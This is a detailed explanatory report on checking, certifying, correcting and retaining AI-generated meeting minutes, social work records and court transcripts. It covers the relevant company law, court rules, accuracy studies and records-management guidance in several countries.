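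Random samples are more useful for testing a tool than for approving one set of minutes. If a clerk finds nothing wrong in 54 clips, the true share of bad clips could be as high as 5.4 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence), or 29 clips in the meeting. If she finds nothing wrong in similar samples from 20 meetings, the limit falls to about 0.3 per cent. To check one set of minutes, she would do better to choose the passages herself. If the minutes record ten decisions, she can play a minute of audio around each in ten minutes and hear the words behind all of them.

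Britain's Home Office has sampled summaries in this way. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 AI summaries (22 per cent) failed the ministry's own check. The ministry has not published its marking form, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the failures were. Asylum seekers are allowed to correct the record of their interview but not to see the summary that the decision-maker reads, although few people are better placed to spot a mistake in it.

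### What governance institutes advise

The Australian joint statement and the British advice agree that AI output is an aid and that the approved minutes are the record. Clifford Chance combines its own advice with points from the guidance on managing meeting information that the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland published in November 2026. The Australian and British approaches differ mainly in how they decide when to use AI. The Australian bodies consider the risks easier to manage in small private companies and charities, and accept that listed or heavily regulated companies may prefer not to use AI for draft minutes. Clifford Chance looks more at the agenda, and suggests restricting the tools for items such as mergers and cyber incidents.

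The Australian statement is clearer about who should check a draft, and Clifford Chance is clearer about which errors to look for. Neither makes playing back the recording part of the review. The Australian bodies ask reviewers to test a draft against their "own understanding and recollection" of the discussion, supported by the secretary's notes. This check should catch an invented decision, but it may not settle whether an engineer said "can" or "can't". The British institute intends to publish further guidance on minute-taking.

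The Australian statement also advises against attributing remarks to individual directors, since the board decides as a body. Leaving out the names also removes many speaker-label errors. The statement does advise recording who voted against a resolution or abstained, so the reviewer should check those names against the audio. Hogan-Doran and Gration note that practice on naming directors may differ in the United Kingdom.

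### How social workers check their drafts

Board guidance describes a careful review by several people. Social workers often do the job alone and under time pressure, as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in a study that it published in February 2026. The study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), a law firm's comment on the study, counts 39 social workers, plus senior staff. Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, gave the total as 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, in a webinar that appears in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

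One social worker found that an AI-generated record described symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had discussed in the conversation. The social worker removed the passage before the record reached the authority's system. Other interviewees reported wrong names and irrelevant remarks about pets or the weather. One called her tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

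Some interviewees checked drafts line by line, and a few took so long that they saved no time. Others spent about two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the text into the case system. None said errors had survived in their own records, but some worried about errors in their colleagues' records. If those worries are justified, the interviewees cannot all be right about their own work. The interviews cannot show how many errors survive, and Bruff said councils' own evaluations seldom help because they focus on efficiency.

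Almost everyone valued the time saved. Some social workers halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved only a few minutes now and then. According to Bruff, some could work normal office hours for the first time in years, and neurodivergent staff found the tools particularly helpful. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026), one of the institute's directors, argues that services should protect part of the saved time for checking rather than treat it all as an efficiency gain. She also points out that the drafts may be as good as an overstretched worker's own notes. A fair test would therefore compare checked AI drafts with the notes that tired people actually write, not with a perfect record.

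CASCAIDr (2026), a social-care advice organisation, reports that the tools require a worker to sign off the output and that everyone nominally agreed the worker was accountable. But Bruff said it was unclear whether the social worker, the council or the company that built the model would answer for a wrong decision about someone's care that resulted from an AI error. Parker adds that a worker may be unable to detect some problems, such as a slight but persistent gender bias across many summaries. Sign-off is weak protection against such errors because each summary can look acceptable by itself.

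A second reviewer helps only if that person checks for accuracy. Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland requires staff to edit every AI note, and line managers also check the notes' quality. Stephen Morgan, who runs the council's social work services, told the CELCIS webinar that managers make sure records are personal to the child and do not look as though AI wrote them. A manager who was not at the meeting can judge the style but cannot spot a plausible invented detail without the audio. By contrast, the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that AI-generated care records be clearly identifiable, according to CASCAIDr.

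People who might be the subject of such records care whether anyone checks them. At the same webinar, Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which English carers read about a needs assessment. In one version, the social worker took notes by hand. In another, AI took the notes and a social worker checked the summary. The third also used AI but didn't mention a check. This last version scored much worse on nearly every measure of fairness. Checked AI notes scored better than manual notes on transparency but worse on privacy. The participants learned only that a check had taken place, so the results do not show whether a two-minute skim would have satisfied them.

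### What approval does in company law

Approval can give minutes a special status as evidence. Company law had a rule of this kind before sound recording existed. Under the Joint Stock Companies Act 1856, courts could admit the minutes of a company's general meeting as evidence if a person who appeared to be its chairman had signed them.

The Companies Act 2006 contains the present British rules on minutes of directors' meetings. Section 248 requires a company to keep the minutes for at least ten years. Under section 249(1), they are evidence (in Scotland, "sufficient evidence") if they appear to have been authenticated by the chair of that meeting or of the next one. If a company has made minutes as the Act requires, section 249(2) treats the meeting as properly called and held, its proceedings as having duly taken place and its appointments as valid, until somebody proves the contrary.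 Section 356 contains similar rules for members' resolutions and general meetings.

Australia sets stricter conditions. Under section 251A of the Corporations Act 2001, a company must enter minutes in its minute book within one month, and the chair must sign them within a reasonable time. A minute that meets both conditions is evidence of the proceeding or resolution "unless the contrary is proved". Hogan-Doran and Gration think an audio file cannot replace the minute because the duty to sign implies a written record. Boards that meet every two months often have to enter a draft before the directors approve it, so an unnoticed AI error can be in the minute book for weeks before the board discusses the text.

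Hogan-Doran and Gration explain that courts trust minutes because the writer usually prepares them soon after the meeting and has no reason to record anything but what happened. AI software can produce a draft even sooner, and it has no personal interest in the outcome. But a language model only processes a transcript, whereas a secretary who writes minutes also witnessed the meeting. If the secretary and directors approve the model's draft without checking it, the minutes have the usual signature but lack much of the human knowledge that normally justifies relying on it.

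The leading Australian case shows how much weight signed minutes can carry. The minutes of a board meeting of James Hardie, a building-materials company, recorded that the directors had approved an announcement to the stock exchange. When the corporate regulator, ASIC, later brought proceedings, the directors disputed this. The minutes did not meet the statutory conditions. They went to the company secretary 51 days after the meeting, according to Dundas Lawyers, and Bright Law's *James Hardie* notes that they were not entered within a month. In 2012 the High Court still relied on them as a formal record the board had adopted soon after the events, and found for ASIC. The court said that, without contrary evidence, ASIC proved its case by producing the minutes.

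### Proving that an approved sentence is false

Suppose a language model invents the sentence "The board approved a bonus of £60,000 for the finance director". The secretary misses it, the board approves the minutes and the chair signs them. The finance director later sues for the bonus and produces the minutes. If the company offers no evidence in reply, she may well succeed.

The company's best reply is the recording of that part of the meeting. It could also use the secretary's notes, the agenda and directors' testimony. Courts rely on such notes. Hogan-Doran and Gration cite a 2011 case in which the judge used a company secretary's detailed handwritten notes to establish what happened at a board meeting.

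Checking the minutes against the transcript can reveal a false mention of a bonus if the error arose in summarising, because the transcript will not mention one. If the speech recogniser produced the false words, they will appear in both documents. That agreement is not independent support, because the minutes were made from the transcript.

Australian lawyers differ on who bears the burden of proof. According to Hogan-Doran and Gration, minutes that meet section 251A's conditions shift the burden to the company and its directors, who must then prove the minutes wrong. A guide published by Mondaq cites *Weeden v Rambaldi*, a 2013 appeal decision in which the court held that the section creates no presumption and that judges must weigh all the evidence for and against the minutes. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the finance director wins only if the burden has shifted, because a claimant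 normally has to prove her case. In Britain, section 249(1) calls authenticated minutes only "evidence", and the words "until the contrary is proved" appear in the separate rule on whether the meeting and its proceedings were in order.

The directors' approval makes the company's position more difficult, because each of them will have to explain why they accepted a false sentence. Saying they didn't read it closely is awkward in Australia, where a judge held in 2013 that directors must exercise a high standard of care when they approve minutes. Evidence that software drafted the text and invented other statements in the same draft would make their explanation more believable, but it would also show that they reviewed the draft poorly.

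Without a recording, both honest and dishonest challenges become harder to resolve. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning from the legal charity JUSTICE about social workers' records. A parent who was misquoted may be unable to prove it, while another may falsely blame the software for something they did say. JUSTICE says that some tools delete audio within 30 days as standard. A board that used such a tool and met every two months would have no audio left when it came to approve its minutes.

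Judges have drawn different conclusions from omissions in minutes. The 2013 judge doubted that directors had discussed important matters that their minutes did not mention, and did not accept that some had abstained when the minutes recorded no abstention. In a 2019 case, another judge noted that minutes are not transcripts and refused to infer from their lack of detail that no discussion took place. A director whose "I abstain" is missing from an AI draft should therefore have it restored before the vote on the minutes.

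### Correcting the minutes

Before approval, the board can amend any draft that does not accurately reflect the meeting, even if the company has already entered it in the minute book. Hogan-Doran and Gration advise recording the amendments in the minutes of the meeting that approves them, and briefly explaining them if the reason isn't obvious. The company should keep the earlier version in some form to show that it met the one-month deadline. Directors may not use an amendment to improve on a decision they now regret.

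An error found after approval needs a new decision. Nobody should quietly replace the sentence in the signed file, because the signature would then appear to cover words that the chair never approved. The secretary should collect the evidence, including any surviving audio, and put the old and new wording before the next meeting. The body then votes on the correction, the new minutes record it, and a note beside the original refers readers to it. *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual that many American organisations follow, allows members to correct approved minutes at any later time by a motion to amend something previously adopted.

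The entry for the invented bonus might read: "The board corrected the minutes of 4 March by deleting the sentence recording a bonus for the finance director. The sentence came from an AI-generated draft, and the recording contains no such decision." The secretary should also send the correction to anyone who received the original, such as the payroll department. A correction made before any dispute is usually more convincing than one made after the finance director's lawyer has written to the company.

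## Certifying transcripts of court proceedings

A court transcript becomes official when one named person certifies it, whereas a board approves its minutes by vote. That person is usually a court reporter, whose job is to take down every word. Software can now do much of the typing, but American courts still expect a person to sign the certification.

### What the reporter certifies

Section 753 of title 28 of the U.S. Code allows federal courts to record their proceedings "by shorthand, mechanical means, electronic sound recording, or any other method". The judge chooses the method, subject to regulations issued by the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body. Until 1982, an official reporter had to attend every session, according to the amendment notes on CounselStack. The court can now designate someone else to produce the record.

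When a party orders a transcript, the reporter or designated person transcribes the original notes or recording, attaches a certificate and gives the clerk a copy. Under 28 USC 753, the certified transcript is prima facie correct. Only transcripts made from certified records are official. Anyone can inspect the original notes or recording free of charge during office hours.

By signing, the reporter certifies that the transcript matches what people said in court, even if a witness lied. The section's wording seems to allow a reporter to start from an ASR draft, in which case the value of the signature depends on how well the reporter checked the draft. Federal courts already separate drafts from certified text. When a reporter supplies a live text feed during a hearing, U.S. Courts' *Transcript Format* requires the label "Realtime Unedited Transcript Only" on every page and forbids the reporter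 from certifying the text.

Georgia has written a certificate for court reporters who transcribe proceedings they did not attend. Under the rule in the Supreme Court of Georgia's *In re: Uniform Superior Court Rules* (2026), which took effect on 26 February, a trained "digital monitor" runs the recording system. If a party wants a transcript, the court sends the audio to a certified court reporter. The reporter must state that the recording was made outside their presence, that they reviewed it, and that the transcript is correct to the best of their ability. They must also certify that they have noted "any possible inaccuracies or limitations inherent in the digital recording". The prescribed wording does not mention software, so a reader cannot tell from the certificate whether ASR wrote the first draft.

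### Depositions and the witness's corrections

A deposition is sworn testimony that lawyers take before trial, usually in an office with no judge present. Rule 30 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an officer, typically a court reporter, to put the witness under oath. The officer must record the testimony personally or direct someone who does so in the officer's presence. Afterwards the officer certifies that the witness was under oath and that the transcript accurately records the testimony. An AI notetaker cannot provide this certification, however accurate its transcript is.

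Under Rule 30(e), which Houston (2020) reproduces, the witness or a party can also ask, before the deposition ends, for the witness to check the transcript. The witness then has 30 days to review the transcript or recording and sign a list of any changes "in form or substance", with reasons. The officer attaches this list, called an errata sheet, to the certificate.

Courts disagree about how much a witness may change testimony on an errata sheet. According to the Federal Bar Association (2019), the traditional majority rule lets a witness change the meaning of an answer, but the original answer stays in the record and the other side can use it to attack the witness's credibility. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question instead reject changes that contradict the testimony.

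The stricter rule could hurt a witness if software dropped the word "not", because putting it back looks like a change of story. In *Thorn v. Sundstrand Aerospace* (2000), a federal appeals court made an exception for changes that plausibly correct a transcription error, such as a dropped "not". With the audio, a witness can prove whether the change corrects the transcript or alters the testimony.

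### Four ways to make the record

Many courts are looking for alternatives to stenographers because they cannot find enough of them. Los Angeles County's main trial court held more than 332,000 hearings without a verbatim record in 2023, according to Chief Justice Guerrero's opinion in *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Superior Court* (2026). Across California, over a million hearings in civil, family and probate cases had no verbatim record in the year to March 2024. Reporters' organisations told the court that poor management and funding choices were partly to blame, and that new licensing routes would bring in more reporters. The court did not decide who was right.

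Courts have four main options:

| Method | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stenographer in the room | Can ask a speaker to repeat; answers for the text | Scarce; salary and page fees; sometimes no audio to check against |
| Audio, typed later by a person | No stenographer needed at the hearing; anyone can replay it | Failed or distant microphones; slow typing |
| ASR draft, checked and certified by a person | Faster than typing from scratch; a person still answers for the text | The draft can influence what the checker hears |
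| ASR alone | Text within minutes at low cost | Nobody has checked the text or answers for it |

A stenographer's great advantage is the ability to interrupt. Kristin Anderson, then president of the National Court Reporters Association, told the ABA Journal that she can have people repeat what she did not hear properly (*Court reporters are fighting back against generative AI*). Employing a stenographer costs money, and a court reporter in Iowa can earn a base salary of $63,000, plus fees for each page of transcript, according to The Wall Street Journal (2026).

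Audio is cheaper to capture, and the parties can check the transcript against it. In Connecticut, which records its hearings, parties challenged 30 of 17,000 transcripts in a year, according to The Marshall Project's *In Court, Where Are Siri and Alexa?* (2019). That is less than 0.2 per cent, but the error rate may be higher, because few people will pay to correct a mistake that does not affect their case. In the California case, reporters and a family lawyer described recordings that had long unintelligible passages and were made by staff who had other duties during the hearing.

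An Ohio court uses ASR with a human certifier. According to Court News Ohio's *Technology Helps Court in Lawrence County Deliver Timely Transcripts*, court reporter Tina Riedel attends every hearing to watch the microphones and the recording software. If someone orders a transcript, the ASR program drafts one for an hour-long hearing in under 15 minutes, and she corrects it while listening to the full audio. She can isolate one microphone or slow down a fast speaker. The drafts of rapid exchanges between lawyers and witnesses are often so poor that she deletes them and types those parts from scratch.

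Riedel and the judge, Andrew Ballard, estimate that the software has halved her production time, but their estimate covers only one courtroom, which has good microphones. Ballard does not consider ASR alone an option and said that "nothing is certified straight from AI."

Riedel's full playback is a much stronger check than the quick skim some social workers give their notes, but the draft may influence what the reporter hears. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) cites earlier research in which seeing a transcript affected what listeners heard in a recording. When a word is unclear, a reporter editing a draft has already read the software's guess, while one typing from scratch has to work it out herself.

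Harrington and colleagues also tested a version of Whisper on clear recordings of 13 young men with Yorkshire or East Midlands accents. About 10 per cent of the transcript was wrong, and most of the substituted words changed the meaning. The researchers could not make out the speech in 69 places. The software wrote words for 57 of these and left out the other 12 without marking a gap. A careful reporter would write "[inaudible]" in all 69, but someone checking the draft might accept a plausible guess. The researchers made their reference transcript by correcting the software's draft, so they may have missed some errors in the same way.

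### Current rules and pilots

On 30 June 2026 Alabama's Supreme Court authorised a three-year voluntary pilot in which audio is the official record. Appeals still require certified written transcripts, and the courts must report each year on accuracy, cost and impact, according to The JCR's *Alabama Supreme Court authorizes voluntary pilot for courtroom audio recording* (2026). The JCR, the stenographers' own journal, also reports that many of the state's circuit judges wore stickers opposing the replacement of court reporters.

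Government Technology described a further-reaching proposal by North Dakota's court administrator to record every court proceeding from January 2026 and allow ASR to replace stenographers and transcribers in producing transcripts. Critics objected over accuracy and confidentiality.

National guidance is more general. The Thomson Reuters Institute/National Center for State Courts AI Policy Consortium's *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025) sets out ethical principles for judges and administrators who use generative AI. Courts have to look to state rules, such as Georgia's, for the details of how to certify a transcript. In Congress, Representative Hageman's *Oversight of AI in Courts Act* (2026) would set up a task force to study whether automatic speech recognition affects the accuracy of court records, including for speakers with accents, dialects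 or speech impediments.

In the Indian state of Kerala, ASR is now the normal method for recording witness testimony, which judges used to write down by hand or dictate to a typist. Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool* reports that four trial courts began testing Adalat AI, a speech-to-text tool, in February 2025. In September, the High Court directed every court in the state to use it from 1 November as the primary means of recording witness testimony. If the tool fails, a court may seek approval to use another. District officers must report each month on how their courts recorded testimony.

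Kerala's courts upload a deposition only after it has been "duly recorded, endorsed and signed", so a person remains responsible for the text. But the High Court's four directions do not set an accuracy standard or require courts to keep the audio. As BOOM's *Can AI Comprehend the Complexities of Indian Courtrooms?* points out, the High Court itself warns in its guidelines that most AI tools produce errors. Without the audio, a witness who notices a wrong word after signing would have little evidence of the error.

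England is testing the accuracy of AI before using it to transcribe court proceedings. Contractors now produce Crown Court transcripts, which can cost victims hundreds or thousands of pounds, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain to test AI for court transcripts* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *HMCTS to pilot AI transcription service for court records* reports that the courts service is studying whether Justice Transcribe, a tool built within the Ministry of Justice, can meet the required accuracy standards for less money. The ministry already uses the tool for probation meetings. Harrington and colleagues note that the ministry's regular data on this use covers the number of meetings and the time saved, but not accuracy.

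### How accurate human reporters are

Court reporters must usually show 95 or 98 per cent accuracy to qualify, depending on the certifying organisation. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested whether reporters in Philadelphia reached that level with African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Its speakers regularly leave out "is", for example, as in "he workin'".

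The 27 participants made up a third of the city's official reporters. Nine native speakers of the dialect recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech, which contained 13 grammatical features in various combinations. The reporters heard each sentence twice, then had ten seconds of silence. They had to write down the words and, although this is not part of their job, paraphrase the sentence in "classroom English".

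On average, the reporters got 82.9 per cent of the words and 59.5 per cent of whole sentences right. None reached 95 per cent on either measure. In 31 per cent of the 2,241 transcriptions, the errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where they did it. In one example from Jones and Kalbfeld's account of the study, "He don't eat meat" became "He's bindling me", which a reader would at least question. In another, "He don't be in that neighborhood" became "We going to be in this neighborhood", which makes sense but is about different people and says the opposite.

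The reporters correctly paraphrased only about a third of the sentences. Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones, and experience made no significant difference. Jones and Kalbfeld blame the reporters' training, because certification tests rely mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges.

These results do not give the error rate of an ordinary trial transcript. The researchers chose sentences for their dialect features and played them without context, and the reporters could not ask a speaker to repeat or explain. On the other hand, the participants said the sound was better than in court, and they heard everything twice. The study does show that a certificate does not guarantee 95 per cent accuracy for every speaker.

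A word accuracy of 82.9 per cent corresponds to a word error rate of roughly 17 per cent, about half the 35 per cent that speech recognisers averaged for Black speakers in Koenecke's 2020 study. This does not show that humans make half as many errors as recognisers, because the recognisers transcribed interviews rather than short, carefully recorded sentences, and they are now several generations old.

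*Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) later compared human and software transcripts of the same recordings, about ten hours of interviews in African American English. Linguists made one version, commercial transcription services made three, and automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems made two. None of the transcribers were working as court reporters, and several of the researchers worked for Rev, which supplied two of the human versions and one of the ASR systems.

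The human versions differed from one another by a WER of 10 to 20 per cent. Many of the differences were stylistic, such as whether to keep "um" and false starts, but some arose because transcribers changed the dialect's grammar to standard English. A recogniser's score could shift by about five percentage points depending on which human version was the reference. The study therefore does not establish whether people or machines are better, and it gives reason to doubt small differences between accuracy figures in general. Rev's software also produced transcripts closer to those of Rev's human transcribers than to anyone else's, probably because it was trained on their work. A checker with the same habits may not notice that the software has "corrected" a witness's grammar.

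To choose between a reporter and ASR, a court would need to test both on its own recordings. Certified reporters and current software would transcribe the same hearings, and independent listeners would mark the errors that change the meaning. Alabama's annual accuracy reports could provide some of this evidence if the courts measure the existing stenographers the same way.

### Correcting the record on appeal

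The Second Circuit explained in *United States v. Carter* (1965) that a certified transcript is only prima facie correct, so courts can correct it. The court added that a judge can make the record "conform to the truth" during the trial as well as on appeal.

In federal appeals, Rule 10(e) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure governs corrections to the record. If both sides agree about an error, they can correct it by a joint statement. If they disagree about what happened in the trial court, that court decides, since its judge was normally there. The appeals court can also have material omissions and misstatements corrected. A party who believes the transcript misquotes a witness should point to the page and line and produce the reporter's notes or the audio. The rule covers only what happened at trial, so parties cannot use it to add evidence they forgot to present.

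When no transcript exists, Rule 10(c) allows the appellant to write a statement of the evidence from the best available means, including the appellant's memory. The other side can object, and the trial court settles the final text. California has a similar procedure for producing a settled statement, which summarizes each relevant witness's testimony. A settled statement can fill a short gap in the record, such as a conversation at the judge's bench, but Guerrero calls the process cumbersome and says it cannot systematically replace a verbatim record.

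In some criminal cases, appeals courts have ordered a new trial instead. The ABA Journal describes an Ohio case, *Cleveland v. McGervey*, in which the trial court did not turn on its audio system until cross-examination had begun. The appeals court could not review the conviction properly, so it sent the case back for retrial. A North Carolina appeals court also ordered a retrial after equipment failed and parts of the victim's testimony were lost.

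In a civil appeal, a missing record usually hurts the person appealing. California courts presume that a judgment is correct, and the appellant has to show an error from the record. Without a record of the hearing, even a good claim will often fail. One of the organisations that brought the California case had turned away dozens of abuse survivors because nobody had recorded their hearings.

Litigants who could not afford a private reporter had to accept a postponement, sometimes more than once, or go ahead without a record. Most courtrooms in the four counties already had recording equipment, but a state statute banned its use in most civil cases. On 10 August 2026 the California Supreme Court unanimously held that, despite the ban, courts must record a hearing electronically if a litigant who cannot afford a private reporter asks for a verbatim record and no official reporter is available.

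The reporters' organisations argued that recordings would be less accurate. The court did not compare the two methods, because a recording "is better than no record at all", and it expected standard procedures to reduce the errors. A week later, Santa Clara County's court announced that it would follow the ruling and had withdrawn its own narrower order, which allowed recording only where fundamental rights were at stake.

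## Deciding which versions to keep, and for how long

When a board approves its minutes, the audio, the transcript, the AI summary, the prompt that produced it and the drafts often still exist. A records manager has to decide which of these are records, which version is official, how long to keep each one and when a dispute requires deletion to stop.

### Which versions are records

The Federal Records Act's definition of a record (44 U.S.C. § 3301) covers only information that an agency makes or receives and has reason to preserve. The National Archives memorandum of August 2026 applies these terms to AI. An agency makes information when its employees or contractors create it as part of their duties. It does not necessarily receive text that an outside platform such as ChatGPT stores, unless someone captures the text in an agency system and uses it officially. An agency can delete non-records,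 including some uncirculated drafts, without a records schedule.

A prompt is likely to be a record if staff save it in an agency system and either circulate it or use it for official business. If the clerk in the footbridge example had told the software to leave out staff advice, her prompt would be worth keeping because it would explain why the minutes omit what the engineer said.

Individual agencies can be stricter. A US Army memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), requires the owners of AI systems to keep prompts and AI-generated content as official records and to capture each round of input, output and feedback. This rule would give someone investigating a false sentence far more evidence, but it also gives the Army far more material to store and search.

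Australia starts from the opposite position to the United States. According to the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, any AI-generated content that a federal agency creates or receives is a Commonwealth record. Agencies can still destroy low-value drafts under a general permission called normal administrative practice. A routine draft may therefore last no longer in Australia than in the United States, but an Australian agency cannot treat it as outside records law.

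### Choosing the official version

Most organisations choose the approved minutes as the main record. The University of Illinois System's *Virtual Artifacts Guide* treats recordings as working aids unless the university specifically designates them otherwise. The New South Wales Government's *Recording virtual meetings* leaves the choice to each public body, but suggests that the recording might be the main record when a meeting deals with a contentious issue or a difficult complainant. People are most likely to dispute exactly what was said in such meetings.

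The law sometimes restricts the choice. A regulation reproduced by FindLaw requires one US federal board to keep a full transcript or recording of meetings it closes to the public for certain reasons. For some other closed meetings, the board can keep minutes instead, but they must describe every view expressed on each item and the reasons for any action. A typical AI summary, which briefly lists decisions and action items, would not meet the requirement for minutes.

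Federal agencies have no general duty to record or transcribe video meetings, as the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) confirmed in its bulletin *Managing Records Created on Collaboration Platforms* (2023). Agencies must document decisions made by video just as they would those made in person. If an agency does record a meeting, the recording's content determines how long the agency must keep it.

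### How long to keep the other versions

Many recordings and drafts fall under General Records Schedule 5.2, which covers two kinds of short-lived federal record. Transitory records are those the agency needs for less than 180 days, and staff can destroy them when they no longer need them. Intermediary records are those staff use to create a later record, and staff can destroy them once the later record exists. Neither category includes material the agency needs for a legal or financial obligation or as evidence of how it made a decision.

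NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) lists meeting recordings as intermediary if staff have fully transcribed them or made them explicitly to produce detailed minutes. Recordings of interviews and interrogations do not qualify. Early drafts also do not qualify if they contain comments that show how officials reached a decision and the final version omits those comments. An agency may therefore have to keep an AI first draft that contains a manager's objections, even after the minutes are finished.

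The schedule works well if the later record is a faithful replacement. An ASR transcript can look complete even if the software has dropped a "no", and NARA does not explain in its answers whether an unchecked transcript counts as full transcription. In an older edition, *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2017), NARA told agencies to keep the earlier record until they had verified the "successful creation" of the final document or no longer needed the earlier one, whichever came later. Agencies could sensibly verify a transcript by playing back the important passages before deleting the audio.

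Outside the US government, the rules vary more. The University of Melbourne's *Meeting records* covers AI summaries explicitly, and the New Zealand Government's *Public information and AI* works through the example of a team that summarises its internal meetings from audio. The table compares them with the other rules:

| Body | Recordings and AI transcripts | When they matter more | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
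| University of Illinois System, unit-level meetings | Up to 120 days or until incorporated into approved minutes, whichever is longer | Governing bodies send approved minutes to the archives after five years | Generally not kept |
| NSW Government, council meetings | Until the council confirms the minutes | For meetings between chief executives and ministers, possibly permanent | No rule given |
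| University of Melbourne | Until administrative use ends, if minutes exist | Without minutes, five years after the last action for most committees, permanently for strategic ones | No rule given |
| National Archives of Australia, routine meetings | Draft transcripts until the agency accepts and files the minutes | Keep AI output that contributes significantly to important decisions | Usually not kept, unless needed to explain important output |
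| New Zealand Government | No fixed period | Keep a summary that people rely on, with the edits staff accepted | Keep if needed to show how a draft arose |

Under the University of Melbourne's rule, if a committee relies on an AI summary and never writes minutes, the university must keep the summary for as long as it would have kept the minutes. This gives committees a reason to write minutes. The New Zealand guidance comes closest to preserving the history of the text, suggesting that agencies may need to keep staff edits and a short note of which tool they used, especially if someone questions the text's accuracy.

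Unlike all five, the University of British Columbia's Records Management Office (2023) puts a video of a committee meeting on the same retention schedule as the minutes in its guidance, so the video is kept permanently if the minutes are.

Illinois and the National Archives of Australia both warn that AI platforms are not designed for keeping records, so staff almost everywhere should move anything they need to keep into a proper records system. The Australian archives also advise agencies to mark any unreviewed transcript they file as AI-generated and unconfirmed. Rules for some sectors override general retention schedules. California, for instance, makes police keep the AI first draft of a report, and financial and medical regulators set separate retention periods.

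### When the audio disappears a day too early

Melbourne warns that Teams and Zoom may store their outputs for as little as 30 days. Suppose that a committee uses a tool with this setting:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The committee meets, and the tool saves the audio, a transcript and a summary |
| 3 | The clerk turns the summary into draft minutes and circulates them |
| 30 | The tool deletes the audio |
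| 31 | The committee meets again to approve the minutes |

On day 31, a member objects that the draft minutes show her supporting a fee increase she opposed. The transcript has a "yes" beside her name. She or another member may have said it, or the software may have added it in error. The clerk could have checked the audio a day earlier, but it has since been deleted, so the committee has to decide from memory.

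Whether the deletion broke a rule depends on where the committee is. A council in New South Wales would have deleted the recording one day too soon. An Illinois department would have deleted it at least 90 days too soon, because the longer of the two periods, 120 days, applies. In Melbourne, the recording can be deleted only after its administrative use has ended, which is hard to argue before anyone has approved the minutes.

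The rule for US federal agencies is less clear. NARA's bulletin allows staff to destroy a recording made only for minutes "once the meeting minutes are created", but it does not define "created". The deletion was proper if the minutes were created when the clerk finished the draft on day 3, but premature if they did not exist until the committee approved them. Waiting for approval is safer, since the main business use of such a recording is to settle questions about the draft.

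The simplest solution is to delete the audio only after the minutes are approved, rather than after a set number of days. A board that meets every two months and cancels one meeting will approve its minutes about 122 days later, so even 120 days can be too short. Illinois avoids this problem with the words "whichever is longer". If the tool accepts only a fixed period, the clerk can export the audio before it expires. If she misses the date, she can ask the system administrator for help, because deleted files are sometimes recoverable. Tuskegee University's Zoom recordings, for example, could be recovered for 30 days after automatic deletion.

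### The arguments for and against early deletion

In *Recent Cases Spotlight Retention Lessons for AI Content from Video Recordings*, Phil Favro, a lawyer who advises companies on electronic evidence, argues for deleting transcripts and summaries regularly. He says they lose most of their value once people have dealt with the action items. After that, they mainly add to the personal data that hackers could steal and the documents that lawyers must read in a lawsuit. They may also contain uncorrected errors.

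Retained versions can take a long time to review. In one copyright case, the New York Times argued that reviewing about 80,000 entries from its internal AI tools would take more than 1,300 hours, according to K&L Gates' *Is AI Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026). That is about a minute per entry, and meeting transcripts are usually much longer than these entries.

Lawyers also worry about having several versions of a meeting's record. Cahill's *A.I. Note Takers in Corporate Meetings* (2026) points out that a verbatim transcript preserves remarks the speaker later withdrew. An opponent can quote those remarks out of context.

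The main argument against deleting the audio early is that it is the best proof that software invented a sentence, such as the one about the finance director's bonus. Cahill warns that transcription errors may be difficult to identify or correct years later, after memories have faded. The firm presents this as a danger of creating transcripts, but it is also a reason to keep the audio for as long as a transcript survives.

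Audio carries its own privacy risks, because it can include side conversations and emotional moments that no minutes would mention. But conflicting versions are less of a concern when the recording is kept, since people can use it to decide which version is right. The worst arrangement is to delete the audio automatically and keep an unchecked transcript, because this leaves most of the legal and privacy risk and removes the means of correcting errors. It would be better to keep everything until the body has approved the minutes and members have had a short time to object, then delete the audio, transcript and summary together. For a dismissal or a disputed contract, the organisation could reasonably keep the audio until the time for bringing a claim has passed.

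Deletion also cannot reach copies that have already left the organisation, so turning off automatic sharing can protect an employer more than any retention schedule. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes the case of Lindsay Waninger, a scientist whom an American engineering company dismissed during a video call in February 2025. The AI notetaker Fireflies.ai kept recording after she left and sent her the transcript, in which one participant hoped that her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination 18 months later.

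### Legal holds and discovery

Once an organisation should expect a lawsuit, it must issue a legal hold and stop deleting relevant material, even if its retention schedule allows deletion. Koestel (2026), in *AI meeting transcripts pose new litigation discovery risks*, advises companies to mention video-meeting transcripts explicitly in the hold notice, because employees may not think of them as documents. The organisation must also switch off automatic deletion, which many platforms carry out after 30 to 90 days.

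The hold should cover chat messages sent during the meeting, and data on attendance, edits and access. Zoom can save chat messages to the host's computer or cloud account, including some private messages between participants.

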